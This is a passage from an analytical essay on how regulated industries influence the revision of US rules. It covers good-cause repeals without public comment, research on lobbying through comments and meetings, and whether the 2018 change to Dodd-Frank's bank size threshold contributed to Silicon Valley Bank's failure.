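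Three months later, the Associated Press (2018) found that the department's analysis had left out up to $117 million in damage that the brakes might have prevented. Officials admitted the omission but called it unintentional and said it would not have changed their decision (Associated Press, 2018; The Salt Lake Tribune, 2018).

The error does not prove capture, since no evidence here shows that railways caused it or that officials made it on purpose. The department's reply could also be right, because adding a missing benefit reverses a decision only if the benefit is larger than the gap between costs and benefits. But the department based the repeal on that comparison, so the public had a right to the correct figures before it acted. The formal process did leave a written calculation that reporters could check, which EPA's notices about chemical tests did not, but the check came too late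 to affect the outcome.

Such errors may be more likely when an agency already wants to repeal a rule. In *Regulatory Blind Spots*, Farber (2026) argues that agencies in the second Trump administration are overlooking key benefits of the rules they are rolling back.

The repealed brake requirement would not have applied to the Norfolk Southern train that derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023 and caught fire while carrying hazardous chemicals, though many people connected the repeal with the accident. The requirement covered trains with at least 70 loaded tank cars of flammable liquids travelling faster than 30 miles an hour. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, pointed out that the East Palestine train was a mixed freight train with only three cars marked as carrying flammable liquids. Whether the 2015 rule should have covered more trains is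 a fair question.

### The 2025 instructions to repeal rules without comment

The chemical test revisions changed a few words at a time without public comment, but in 2025 President Trump told agencies to use the good cause exception to repeal whole regulations. On 19 February he ordered them to identify, by 20 April, rules they considered unlawful or harmful to the national interest, as Bloomberg Tax reported in *Loper Bright Doesn't Allow Abuse of the 'Good Cause' Exception*. On 9 April the White House (2025) sent agency heads a memorandum telling them to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without notice and comment wherever the exception allowed it. The law firm Wiley explained in *Trump Directs Agencies to Quickly Repeal Unlawful Regulations, Without Notice-and-Comment* (2025) that agencies were to prioritize rules that conflicted with ten recent Supreme Court decisions.

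The best known of these is *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency. The White House justified skipping public comment by arguing that enforcing an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest and that comments are unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal.

A defence of the memorandum, published on the Yale Journal on Regulation's website, adds that an agency has only the power Congress gives it, so a rule without legal authority cannot stand, however popular its results. This argument is persuasive where a court has already decided the point, but much less so where officials rely on their own reading of a statute, because a commenter might show that they have misread it. Yet the White House regulatory office later advised agencies to use the exception for rules that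 were unlawful "in the agency's current view".

Some supporters of deregulation were uneasy about using the good-cause exception to repeal rules. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation called the exception an "alluring shortcut" in *OIRA Urges Agencies to Invoke APA Good-Cause Exception for Unlawful Rules* and said agencies should use it only in the rarest circumstances. The Competitive Enterprise Institute noted in *The deregulation machine hits bureaucratic resistance* that agencies had typically used the exception to adopt rules, so using it to repeal them would be an ambitious test.

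The main court decisions since then bear on the memorandum only indirectly, because they do not concern safety rules repealed under it. In March 2026 Judge Randy Moss held that the Justice Department had to complete notice and comment before making it easier to dismiss immigration appeals, as Townhall reported. During the pandemic, according to Inside Higher Ed, another judge set aside two visa rules because the first Trump administration had not shown that unemployment justified skipping notice and comment. Courts also apply procedural law to rules that tighten regulation. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, faulted the Biden administration's procedure for setting efficiency standards for stoves, as Law360 reported in *5th Circ. Douses Biden-Era Gas Stove Efficiency Regs*.

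An administration can also avoid notice and comment by declining to defend a rule in court. In August 2025 a federal judge in Louisiana struck down a 2023 wage rule for seasonal farmworkers after the administration said it would not fight an employer group's request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Vacates H-2A Farmworker Wage Rule Opposed by Industry* (2025). Wage standards went back to regulations from 2010. The law firm Clark Hill described this as a way to change policy without writing a new rule, and objected that it denied the public a chance to comment.

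The tactic does not always succeed. Business groups and Republican-led states challenged EPA's tighter limits on soot, and the administration itself asked the court to throw the limits out (Law360, *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*). The federal appeals court in Washington refused in June 2026, rejecting the challengers' claim that EPA had lacked the power to issue the rule (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). At a hearing, judges on the same court also sounded doubtful about how EPA had extended deadlines for cutting methane from oil and gas production, though doubts at a hearing do not decide the case (Law360, *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*).

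The courts' power to enforce these procedures may change. The administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may strike down an agency rule for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If the Court decides they may not, a successful challenge to an unlawful repeal might help only the people who sued. That ruling would also make it harder for an administration to get rid of a rule by conceding a lawsuit, because that tactic works best when one judge can strike down the rule nationwide.

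## Comments and meetings on proposed changes

Suppose the agency in the solvent example does invite comments on testing detectors every 90 days instead of every 30. The warehouse operators can try to influence the agency before it publishes the proposal. They can also submit written comments, attend meetings, make their case during White House review, and petition or sue once the rule is final. Written comments go into a public file, or docket, but the agency need not include conversations it had before publishing the proposal. Researchers have mostly studied these contacts on new rules, so applying their results to revisions requires some inference.

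### Before the proposal

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) follows 90 of EPA's air toxics rules from the first recorded contact to later revisions. Law students coded the docket indexes, which list letters, calls and meetings. EPA took almost four years on average to prepare a proposal and about a year and a half to turn it into a final rule. Before the average proposal, it recorded 170 contacts with industry. About half came from EPA's formal requests for information, and the rest were informal. State regulators averaged nine contacts per rule and public interest groups fewer than one. EPA had no duty to log these contacts, so the true numbers are probably higher.

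Much of this contact was necessary because EPA had to base its limits on what the best-performing plants achieved, and the companies had the data. Court decisions also encourage early contact, because an agency may have to invite comments again if its final rule departs too far from the proposal. Officials therefore try to publish a proposal that is close to finished. One company official described spending nine months on a 300-page draft regulation and supporting text, which the company gave EPA before the agency had really begun its own work.

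*Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober 2020) uses the Federal Reserve's rule on debit card fees to show that early decisions can survive strong opposition. Dodd-Frank required the fees banks earn on debit card payments to be reasonable, which left several designs open. Federal Reserve staff surveyed 131 banks about their costs and proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction, the median cost. About 11,000 comments, hearings in Congress and a narrowly defeated repeal bill followed. Opponents won a much higher cap of about 21 cents, the survey's 80th percentile, but the final rule was still a price cap.

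The regulators implementing Dodd-Frank published logs of their meetings, which gave researchers an unusual view of this stage. Krawiec (2013), in *Don’t “Screw Joe the Plummer”*, used them to study the Volcker rule, which restricts banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. Krawiec read roughly 8,000 letters to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of US financial regulators, and the logs of meetings that five agencies held before the proposal. According to The Faculty Lounge's *The Sausage Making of Financial Reform, II* (2011), 7,316 of the letters were nearly identical copies of one form letter, and another 515 came from individuals who had not used it. Krawiec found considerable public activity but "a stark difference in investment" between financial institutions and everyone else.

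These numbers measure effort rather than success. So do the counts in the Sunlight Foundation's *What the banks’ three-year war on Dodd-Frank looks like* (2013), which covered regulators' meetings on the whole Dodd-Frank Act. Goldman Sachs had attended 222 meetings and JPMorgan Chase 207. The most active group in favour of reform, a coalition of consumer and labour organisations, had attended 43 and ranked 32nd.

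### Written comments

A written comment has legal force even if it does not persuade the agency. Levin (2025) explains that about a decade ago the Supreme Court recast the agency's duty to answer significant comments as a procedural requirement of the Administrative Procedure Act. Someone who does not raise an objection at this stage generally cannot raise it in court later, so commenters write partly for a future judge. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organised interests sent massive comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for litigation, while individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information.

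Libgober gives examples of what firms request. Zions, a group of community banks, questioned whether it should face the same requirements as a much larger international bank. Wells Fargo asked regulators to give size less weight in a formula for identifying systemically important banks, and asked for a full year to comply with another rule. Other firms wanted exemptions, or vaguer wording that would leave room for later negotiation. A firm that fails to get such a change in the original rule can ask for it again as a revision.

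*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) tested whether comments affect final rules, using almost 1,700 comments on 40 rules that four agencies issued between 1994 and 2001. Businesses sent 57 percent of the comments and public interest groups sent 6 percent. Only business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, and that influence grew with their share of the comments.

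An earlier study, published by Marissa Golden in 1998, found no such pattern in eight rules. Agencies seldom made major changes, and when they did, they tended to side with supporters of the proposal. The 40 rules in the later study drew little public notice, and Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict the most business influence over such rules. The later study's result may not hold for well-known rules, but most revisions get little public attention.

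In the air toxics study, industry sent 81 percent of the comments, an average of 35 per rule. Public interest groups averaged 2.4 and did not comment on more than half of the rules. Commenters raised about 22 significant issues per rule, and EPA changed the proposal in response to about 13 of them. Of those changes, 83 percent weakened the rule. EPA tended to make more weakening changes when industry sent more comments (a correlation of 0.56).

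This is the clearest evidence that comments tend to push rules in one direction, but it has several gaps. EPA rarely named the commenter behind a change, so the researchers assumed that weakening changes came from industry. They did not measure how much each change mattered, and coders often disagreed about changes that favoured the public interest side. EPA might also have proposed stricter limits than it wanted, expecting to relax them later. Wagner, Barnes and Peters doubt this, because courts examine each objection separately and give an agency no credit for compromising with industry. They also note that environmental groups won five of the six cases that reached a judgment. Those groups presumably chose to challenge rules they thought they could defeat in court, so their record does not show that the other rules were too weak.

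Environmental groups had put their effort into lawsuits instead. EPA issued 73 percent of the rules under court orders enforcing deadlines it had missed, and the researchers believe environmental groups brought most or all of those lawsuits. Such cases are cheap and nearly always succeed. But a hurried agency may depend even more on industry for technical information, so a group that forces EPA to act and then leaves the details to others may get a weaker rule.

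*When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study, found that for rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer language, and significantly less often when they wanted a different policy. A high rate of change can therefore include many minor edits.

### Information capture

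In 2010 the law professor Wendy Wagner gave the name "information capture" to a process in which regulated firms gain control over decisions by supplying large amounts of technically complex information. Other participants run out of time and money, so the agency deals mainly with the firms. This can happen without any official taking a bribe or hoping for a job.

An agency cannot safely ignore a detailed objection, because a court may send the rule back if the answer is inadequate. This encourages commenters to raise many points, with little reason to be brief. The agency's answers make the next document longer and more technical, so outsiders need more expertise to follow it. Those who give up lose their influence over the text and usually their right to sue, so the agency has more to fear from regulated firms than from anyone else.

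Suppose that the solvent agency publishes a 300-page proposal and twelve operators each file 150 pages of test data. Someone who reads 20 pages an hour would need 105 hours to get through all 2,100 pages. A volunteer engineer who gives a residents' group five hours a week would finish about 850 pages in a 60-day comment period, and would still have to write a reply. The operators can pay consultants to do the work. (These numbers are invented.)

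Some firms may deliberately file large amounts of material to overwhelm reviewers. Wagner, Barnes and Peters quote a 1978 book on regulatory strategy that advised firms to bury a damaging document "in a mountain of irrelevant material" if they could not lawfully withhold it. But the residents would be just as unable to check the data if every operator filed only accurate, relevant material in good faith.

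Agencies can counteract the imbalance by seeking out people who have not commented, and some have done so. In their 2021 study of 125 rules at EPA, OSHA and the FCC, Wagner and colleagues found that all three agencies consulted outsiders far more than the law required, often before or after the comment period. The researchers still judged the process at EPA and OSHA "problematic, if not dysfunctional", and thought the FCC's approach more promising.

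### Newer evidence on comments

Recent research casts some doubt on how much influence firms gain by commenting on proposed rules. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change, according to the summary in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

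Researchers should therefore not treat a citation as a sign of influence. This caution applies to *Why Comment?* (Kinnard 2026), which found that the Securities and Exchange Commission cited members of Congress more for the quality of their comments than for their institutional power. The finding shows which members the Commission answered, but they may not be the ones whose requests it followed.

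Love's result does not show that firms lack influence, either. The text did change in the remaining third of cases, and one change to a threshold or deadline may matter more to an industry than many rejected requests. An unchanged text can also suit a firm that got what it wanted before publication. If the solvent operators persuade officials to propose 90 days, they can file comments supporting the proposal, and the agency can cite those comments when it keeps the text as it is.

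Tran and colleagues tested part of the information capture theory on AI policy. They collected comments from 40 dockets at ten US agencies and removed short comments and mass mailings, leaving 2,664. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and sort them into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

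| Commenter | Sources cited, compared with a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times as many |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times as many |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times as many |
| Individuals | 0.6 times as many |

Businesses relied heavily on websites and cited far fewer research articles than universities did. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means to information capture. They suggest that the greater risk comes from a few organisations that repeatedly cite their own work. The 38 heaviest self-citers, which included universities and civil society organisations as well as businesses, made 55 percent of all self-citations.

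Comparing comments of equal length indicates how well commenters document their claims, but it is a weak test of Wagner's theory, which is partly about volume. In the study's model, doubling a comment's length multiplies the expected number of sources by about 2.4, so a business comment twice as long as a civil society comment would cite about as many sources. The researchers also left out appended reports and other extra attachments, which could be a large part of what an agency has to read. And a firm's own test results or cost figures may need no citation, although often only the firm has this information.

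Trade associations were counted separately from businesses, though they often represent the same firms. They cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, and Tran and colleagues suggest that firms describe their experience and leave the legal case to their associations. The figures for businesses alone may therefore understate what industry as a whole supplies.

The study also cannot show whether any evidence influenced a rule. Many of the 40 dockets were requests for information, in which an agency asks questions before deciding whether to regulate, and many had not led to a regulation. The researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources, and public comments do not cover private meetings and calls. The results are equally consistent with AI companies having little influence over agencies and with companies making their most detailed case in private.

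### What a meeting may be worth

Libgober used share prices to compare meetings with comments. The Federal Reserve published 904 logs of meetings on Dodd-Frank between 2010 and 2018. Libgober matched these and the written comments to listed companies, then found the minute at which the Federal Reserve announced each of 52 proposed rules and 37 final ones. A company's share price should have risen soon after an announcement if investors thought the rule was better for the company than they had expected.

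Companies that had met officials before a proposal gained more than $10 billion in total, beyond normal market movements, within three hours of the announcements. Their most similar competitors that had not met officials also gained, but less. The difference was between $1.5 billion and $5 billion, depending on the time allowed for prices to adjust. When the Federal Reserve announced final rules, companies that had commented did about as well as their most similar competitors that had not.

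Libgober's explanation is that staff have the most freedom early on, and a meeting lets a company speak to them directly at that stage. Comments arrive later, and junior lawyers or contractors often summarise them for the officials in charge.

Comments still seem to have brought companies some benefit. Libgober checked the first three requests in each of 215 company comments. About three-quarters of the companies got at least part of one request, but only 5 percent got all three in full. Shares in companies that won a concession did better than shares in those that won nothing. However, companies that commented had no clear advantage over competitors that didn't, perhaps because a concession in a general rule helps both.

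The meetings may not have caused the share price gains. Companies ask for meetings when they have a lot at stake, and those that did may have differed from their competitors in ways Libgober could not measure. He calls a causal link plausible but more speculative than the price movements themselves. A gain for shareholders is also not necessarily a loss for the public, since officials may have learned in a meeting that part of a draft was needlessly expensive.

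### White House review

When the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews a significant rule, outsiders can ask to meet its officials. Since 1993 the office has had to log these meetings. They give firms a late chance to change a rule, after the agency has considered the comments and settled on a final draft.

In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied 1,526 final rules that the White House office reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Outsiders had lobbied on 126 of them. For those rules, they used plagiarism-detection software to compare the draft the agency sent to the White House with the published version. The median rule changed by 11 percent. Rules that drew more lobbying tended to change more, and each additional meeting attended only by industry was associated with a further 2.3 percentage points of change.

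Haeder and Yackee found no statistically significant link for meetings attended only by public interest groups, and infer that these groups do not have the same influence as industry. But their estimate for public interest groups was larger than their estimate for industry, at about 5 percentage points per meeting, and much less certain. The data therefore cannot establish that the White House responds more to industry.

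The software also could not show whether a change made a rule stricter or weaker. In one of the study's examples, the Food and Drug Administration was withdrawing permission to use ozone-depleting substances in certain medicines. A group lobbied to delay the change for a common asthma drug, and the published rule allowed an extra year. In another, a union of administrative law judges lobbied on a Social Security rule, and the final version turned a mandatory scheduling programme into a three-year pilot. Both rules changed existing arrangements, so the sample evidently includes revisions, but Haeder and Yackee did not produce a separate estimate for them.

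*OIRA and the Public*, in The Regulatory Review, defends the office by arguing that meetings play a small part, since reviewers rely on written comments and the views of other agencies, and meetings rarely bring out anything new. Meetings might still matter without new facts. Haeder and Yackee argue that the White House learns from lobbying how strongly a group objects and how much political trouble a rule may cause.

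### Petitions and settlements after the final rule

A firm that is unhappy with a final rule can seek a revision by petitioning or suing the agency. In many lawsuits, the two sides negotiate a settlement in private before a judge rules. A trade association's lawyer told the researcher Cary Coglianese that some firms sue just to "go back to the agency and basically kind of renegotiate the regs".

Fewer people take part after a rule is final. Coglianese found that 267 individuals and groups commented on an EPA rule on wood preserving, but only three groups went to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won some of their points during the comment period. They did not join the litigation, and it directly undercut those gains. A group that wants to keep a protection may therefore have to defend it then, when there is less publicity and the work costs more.

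Industry does not always dominate petitions and lawsuits over rules. Wagner, Barnes and Peters found petitions or lawsuits over 20 of the 90 air toxics rules. Industry filed alone on nine, public interest groups filed alone on four, and both filed on the other seven, which was far more balanced than the contacts before the proposals. But the researchers found no petition or lawsuit for at least half of the rules that EPA later revised, and their sources may have missed settlements that changed only EPA's guidance.

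There is less evidence on how lobbying affects revisions than on how it affects new rules. The air toxics comments and the Dodd-Frank meetings mostly concerned new rules, and many of the AI dockets did not concern a rule at all. The imbalance could well be greater for revisions, since agencies make most of them without notice and comment and the rest attract less publicity. But people commenting on a revision may be able to draw on several years' experience with the original rule.

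Heavy lobbying does not necessarily lead to large revisions, as the Volcker rule illustrates. Schiff (2020), writing in the *Columbia Business Law Review*, described the feedback regulators received as unbalanced but called the rule's evolution up to that point "surprisingly modest".

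## The 2018 change to Dodd-Frank's bank size threshold

Coffee cited the size threshold for calling a bank systemically important as an example of a detail too technical to interest most people. Congress raised that threshold in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank, which had asked for the change, failed in March 2023, and officials still disagree about whether the old rules would have helped.

### The $50 billion line

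Before the 2008 crisis, American regulators applied much the same safety rules to banks of every size. Dodd-Frank ended this in 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* (2023), the Act automatically put every bank holding company (a company that owns banks) with more than $50 billion in assets under enhanced rules, which the Federal Reserve had to make stricter than those for smaller banks. These companies needed more capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and enough cash or easily sold assets to survive a loss of funding. They also had to undergo stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined crisis, and write "living wills," which are plans for winding themselves up.

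The $50 billion threshold applied to bank holding companies, so the enhanced rules never covered Signature Bank or First Republic, which had none. Zions gave up its holding company in 2018, reportedly to escape the rules, after a council of regulators agreed that it was unlikely to threaten financial stability. The council could also have recommended a higher threshold, but the threshold stayed at $50 billion until Congress changed it.

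Even people who favoured strict regulation thought the $50 billion threshold was too low. Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor who led its work on bank rules, suggested raising it to $100 billion in 2014. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Act is named after, also came to support a higher figure, though he joined Signature Bank's board in 2015. The threshold put regional lenders in the same legal class as JPMorgan Chase, which had about 50 times their assets.

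Supporters of a change also argued that compliance cost mid-sized banks too much. Some compliance work, such as building a stress-testing department, costs a small bank nearly as much as a large one. If it cost every bank $50 million a year (an invented figure), that would equal 0.1 percent of assets for a bank with $50 billion and 0.002 percent for a bank with $2.5 trillion. A single cut-off also gives a bank just below it a reason to stop growing, or to merge with a rival and spread the cost over more assets.

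These are good arguments for a higher threshold, but they do not settle how high it should be. The American economy grew by about 37 percent in current dollars between 2010 and 2018, so a threshold that kept pace would have reached about $69 billion. Raising it further depends on the claim that Congress set the original figure too low. A bank's size also does not show how much damage its failure would do, because several mid-sized banks may hold similar assets and depend on similar depositors.

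### The campaign for relief

Silicon Valley Bank joined the campaign early. In March 2015 its chief executive, Greg Becker, submitted a statement to the Senate Banking Committee asking Congress to raise the threshold. The bank had about $40 billion in assets and expected to cross the existing threshold soon. Becker argued that mid-sized banks like his posed no systemic risk and that the cost of the enhanced rules would reduce their lending. Many other regional banks also wanted a higher threshold, and there is no evidence that his statement changed the outcome.

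Banks had another opportunity in the agencies' ten-year review. The Economic Growth and Regulatory Paperwork Reduction Act of 1996 requires the main banking regulators to review their rules at least once a decade. They group the rules by subject, publish each group and ask the public which are outdated, unnecessary or unduly burdensome. They must then remove unnecessary rules where appropriate, and tell Congress which complaints they can deal with themselves and which need legislation.

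The second review ran from 2014 to 2017. The agencies held six public meetings and received more than 200 written comments, and bankers used the review to ask for higher dollar thresholds. Regulators could not change the $50 billion threshold themselves because Congress had written it into the statute, but the bankers' complaint became part of the official record. The 1996 Act does not require the agencies to ask which rules have become too weak. They can still tighten a rule at any time, but the review collects evidence mainly about cost. The agencies began a third review in 2024.

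By 2017 both the House and the Treasury wanted wider relief. According to *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)* (Perkins, Getter and colleagues, 2018), the House passed a more sweeping bill that June, and the Treasury recommended many of the changes that later became law. The Senate passed its own bill on 14 March 2018 by 67 votes to 31. The House passed the Senate bill on 22 May by 258 to 159, and President Trump signed it two days later.

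Senators debated the change openly on the floor, and seventeen members of the Democratic caucus voted for it. Opponents said it would release about 25 of the 38 largest American banks from the automatic rules. According to Perkins and colleagues, they also objected that the benefits would go to large and profitable banks. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the chance of a large bank failing was low and that the bill would raise it slightly.

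The threshold was one section in a bill with six titles. Other sections let consumers freeze their credit reports, kept some medical debts of veterans off those reports and reduced paperwork for small local lenders. Legislators who wanted those provisions had to vote for the new threshold too, so the vote totals do not show how much support the threshold had on its own.

### What the 2018 Act changed

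The Act replaced one line with three tiers.

| Bank's assets | Under the 2010 Act | Under the 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion to $100 billion | Enhanced rules apply | Exempt, except that a publicly traded bank still needs a risk committee |
| $100 billion to $250 billion | Enhanced rules apply | Federal Reserve stress tests apply, and it may add most other enhanced rules |
| Above $250 billion | Enhanced rules apply | Enhanced rules apply |

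The eight American banks that international regulators class as globally important remain subject to all the enhanced rules, whatever their size. The Act also raised the threshold at which a bank must run its own stress tests from $10 billion to $250 billion, and allowed the Federal Reserve to test middle-tier banks less often, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023).

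The 2010 law had applied every enhanced rule to a middle-tier bank, such as one with $150 billion in assets, and let the Federal Reserve adjust the details. The 2018 Act applied most of those rules to such a bank only if the Federal Reserve decided that they would promote financial stability or the bank's own safety. Officials now had to justify any protection they wanted to keep, and it would lapse if they did nothing.

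### The Federal Reserve's 2019 tailoring rule

In October 2019, after notice and comment, the Federal Reserve set out how it would use this discretion. Its "tailoring" rule sorted large banks into four categories. Category I contains the eight globally important banks, and Category II covers other banks with at least $700 billion in assets or $75 billion in cross-border activity. Category III starts at $250 billion in assets. Most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion went into Category IV, although a bank in this range could move up if, for example, it relied heavily on short-term borrowing from other financial firms.

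Category IV banks got the most relief. The Federal Reserve would stress-test them every two years instead of every year, and they no longer had to run and publish their own tests or write a living will for the holding company. Most no longer had to meet the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to pay what customers and lenders would withdraw in a bad month:

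liquid assets ÷ expected net outflows over 30 days of stress ≥ 100 percent

The 2018 Act did not require the Federal Reserve to drop this ratio for banks in the middle tier. Lael Brainard, the only governor to vote against the tailoring rule, objected that it went further than the law demanded. Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, blames decisions by the Federal Reserve's board for the conditions that led to Silicon Valley Bank's failure. That criticism is fair on liquidity. But Congress had told the board to tailor its rules and had made relief the default, so the board's choice was close to what the legislators who voted for the Act expected.

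### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

Silicon Valley Bank passed $50 billion in assets in 2017 and would soon have come under the original law's enhanced rules. Instead, the 2018 Act exempted it while its assets stayed below $100 billion. Its assets then grew from about $71 billion at the end of 2019 to more than $210 billion two years later, as technology companies raised a great deal of money and deposited much of it there.

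The bank entered Category IV in 2021, but the rules gave it time to adjust, so it would not have taken its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bank had not been phased into most enhanced requirements when it failed, and attributes this to its rapid growth. Growth explains the timing only because the Act had raised the asset threshold that triggered the phase-in. If the phase-in had begun when the bank crossed $50 billion, it would have ended well before 2023.

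The bank had put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year loses about 20 percent of its price if new bonds pay 4 percent. The Federal Reserve began raising rates steeply in March 2022, and the bank's customers began to withdraw their deposits. In March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and said it needed new capital.

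According to Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured, so their owners could lose money if it failed (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). Depositors withdrew $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the next day, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March. Signature failed at the same time, and First Republic failed within two months.

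### Whether the old rules would have made a difference

In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published its own review, led by Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision. The Federal Reserve (2023) announced four findings: Silicon Valley Bank's board and managers had failed to manage its risks, supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable it was, they had not made it fix the problems they found, and the tailoring approach had hindered effective supervision. The review faulted the tailoring changes for "reducing standards, increasing complexity, and promoting a less assertive supervisory approach", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *‘Unflinching’ Fed panel report reveals causes of Silicon Valley Bank’s downfall*.

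The review's most specific evidence concerns liquidity. It estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have had to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio. Measured against that ratio, the bank's easily sold assets were about 9 percent short of the requirement in December 2022 and about 17 percent short in February 2023. If the ratio called for $50 billion, for instance, a 17 percent shortfall would leave the bank with $41.5 billion. (The $50 billion is only an illustration.)

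These estimates use the bank's actual balance sheet. If the ratio had applied, its managers would presumably have held more liquid assets to comply, and there might have been no shortfall. Otherwise, the bank would have had to report the shortfall to its regulator and, if it lasted, submit a plan to correct it. Either way, the rule would have forced a change some months before the run.

That change would probably not have been enough for the bank to survive the run. The ratio assumes that ordinary companies will withdraw 40 percent of their uninsured deposits within 30 days from accounts they don't use for daily payments. Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw about $140 billion in two days, roughly 80 percent of all its deposits. But with more cash, the bank might not have needed to sell bonds at a loss, and the announcement of that sale set off the run. The review similarly concluded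 that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to the Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

The old capital rules would have helped only somewhat. They would have required the bank to subtract from its capital any losses on bonds it was prepared to sell. But it had classified most of its bonds as held to maturity, and neither the old nor the new rules counted losses on those. At the end of 2022, these uncounted losses came to about $15 billion, nearly as much as the bank's equity.

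An earlier stress test might not have caught the problem either. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 was a deep recession in which interest rates stayed near zero. Long-term bonds hold their value or gain in such a recession, so the bank could have passed while remaining exposed to losses from rising rates. Restoring a stress test therefore does little good unless it covers the relevant risk.

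### Critics who blame managers and supervisors

Many critics thought the review overstated the importance of the 2018 changes. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* objected to the review blaming the reform of mid-sized bank regulation. Senator Tim Scott, then the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, opposed punishing well-run banks for what he called "unique bank and supervisory failures" (Connecticut Public (2023)). Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell supported Barr's recommendations.

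The critics are right that the bank was badly managed. The review called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and found that when the bank's own models showed danger from rising rates, managers changed the models' assumptions instead of reducing the risk. But this is also a reason to want a liquidity ratio with assumptions set by a regulator, which a bank's managers cannot change. Poor management and weaker rules can both contribute to a failure, and safety rules exist partly to limit the damage that poor managers do.

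Signature and First Republic are better evidence for the critics. Neither was ever subject to the enhanced rules, so the 2018 Act cannot have removed those rules from them. Both had many uninsured depositors when rising interest rates had reduced the value of banks' assets. Their failures suggest that a bank could get into serious trouble in 2023 without the change in threshold, though the panic over Silicon Valley Bank contributed to both failures. They also show that the 2010 law had left out some large banks that needed closer supervision.

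Supervision is harder to separate from the rules. The law firm Davis Polk reads the September 2023 report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general as blaming tailoring for lighter supervision only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets (*Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 2023). By contrast, a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website cites both official reviews as finding fault with the 2019 rule. Even on Davis Polk's narrower reading, supervision was lighter during years when the bank was growing quickly and would have been under the enhanced rules if Congress had kept the old threshold.

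A new review of the failure by the consulting firm Starling has reopened the argument. Bowman, who had voted for the tailoring rule as a governor, commissioned the review and presented its first findings in September 2026. By her account, supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, but they thought it was personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong, and they were unsure who had the authority to decide. Bowman said that tailoring had not caused the delays. Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* summarised the findings as clearing deregulation altogether, which goes further than what Bowman said. Even if tailoring did not slow supervisors down, it could still have led the bank to hold less liquidity.

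Bowman also defended Randal Quarles, the former vice chair who designed the tailoring rule, by pointing out that he stepped down in October 2021, before the bank's problems became most apparent. He therefore can't be blamed for mishandling the bank in 2022, but the rule stayed in force after he left.

Outsiders cannot yet check Starling's work. The Federal Reserve had not released the full report when Bowman spoke, and the first findings assess three earlier government reviews, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026). In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators wrote that the firm appeared closely connected to Quarles. Starling's investigator promised "facts, not politics", according to *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (Campbell, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called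 the findings an attempt to rewrite history to justify more deregulation.

Barr's review had a similar weakness, since he wanted stricter rules and its conclusions supported them. The parts of each account that go against its sponsor's interests therefore deserve more weight. Barr's review conceded that stricter rules might not have saved the bank, and Bowman's summary concedes that the Federal Reserve's own staff failed to act. On the available evidence, the weaker rules removed a requirement that would probably have forced the bank to hold more liquid assets or disclose a shortfall to its regulator, but nobody has shown that the weaker rules were the main reason it failed. "Telling capture from correction" discusses whether the banks' role in getting those rules amounts to capture.

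### The attempt to tighten capital rules

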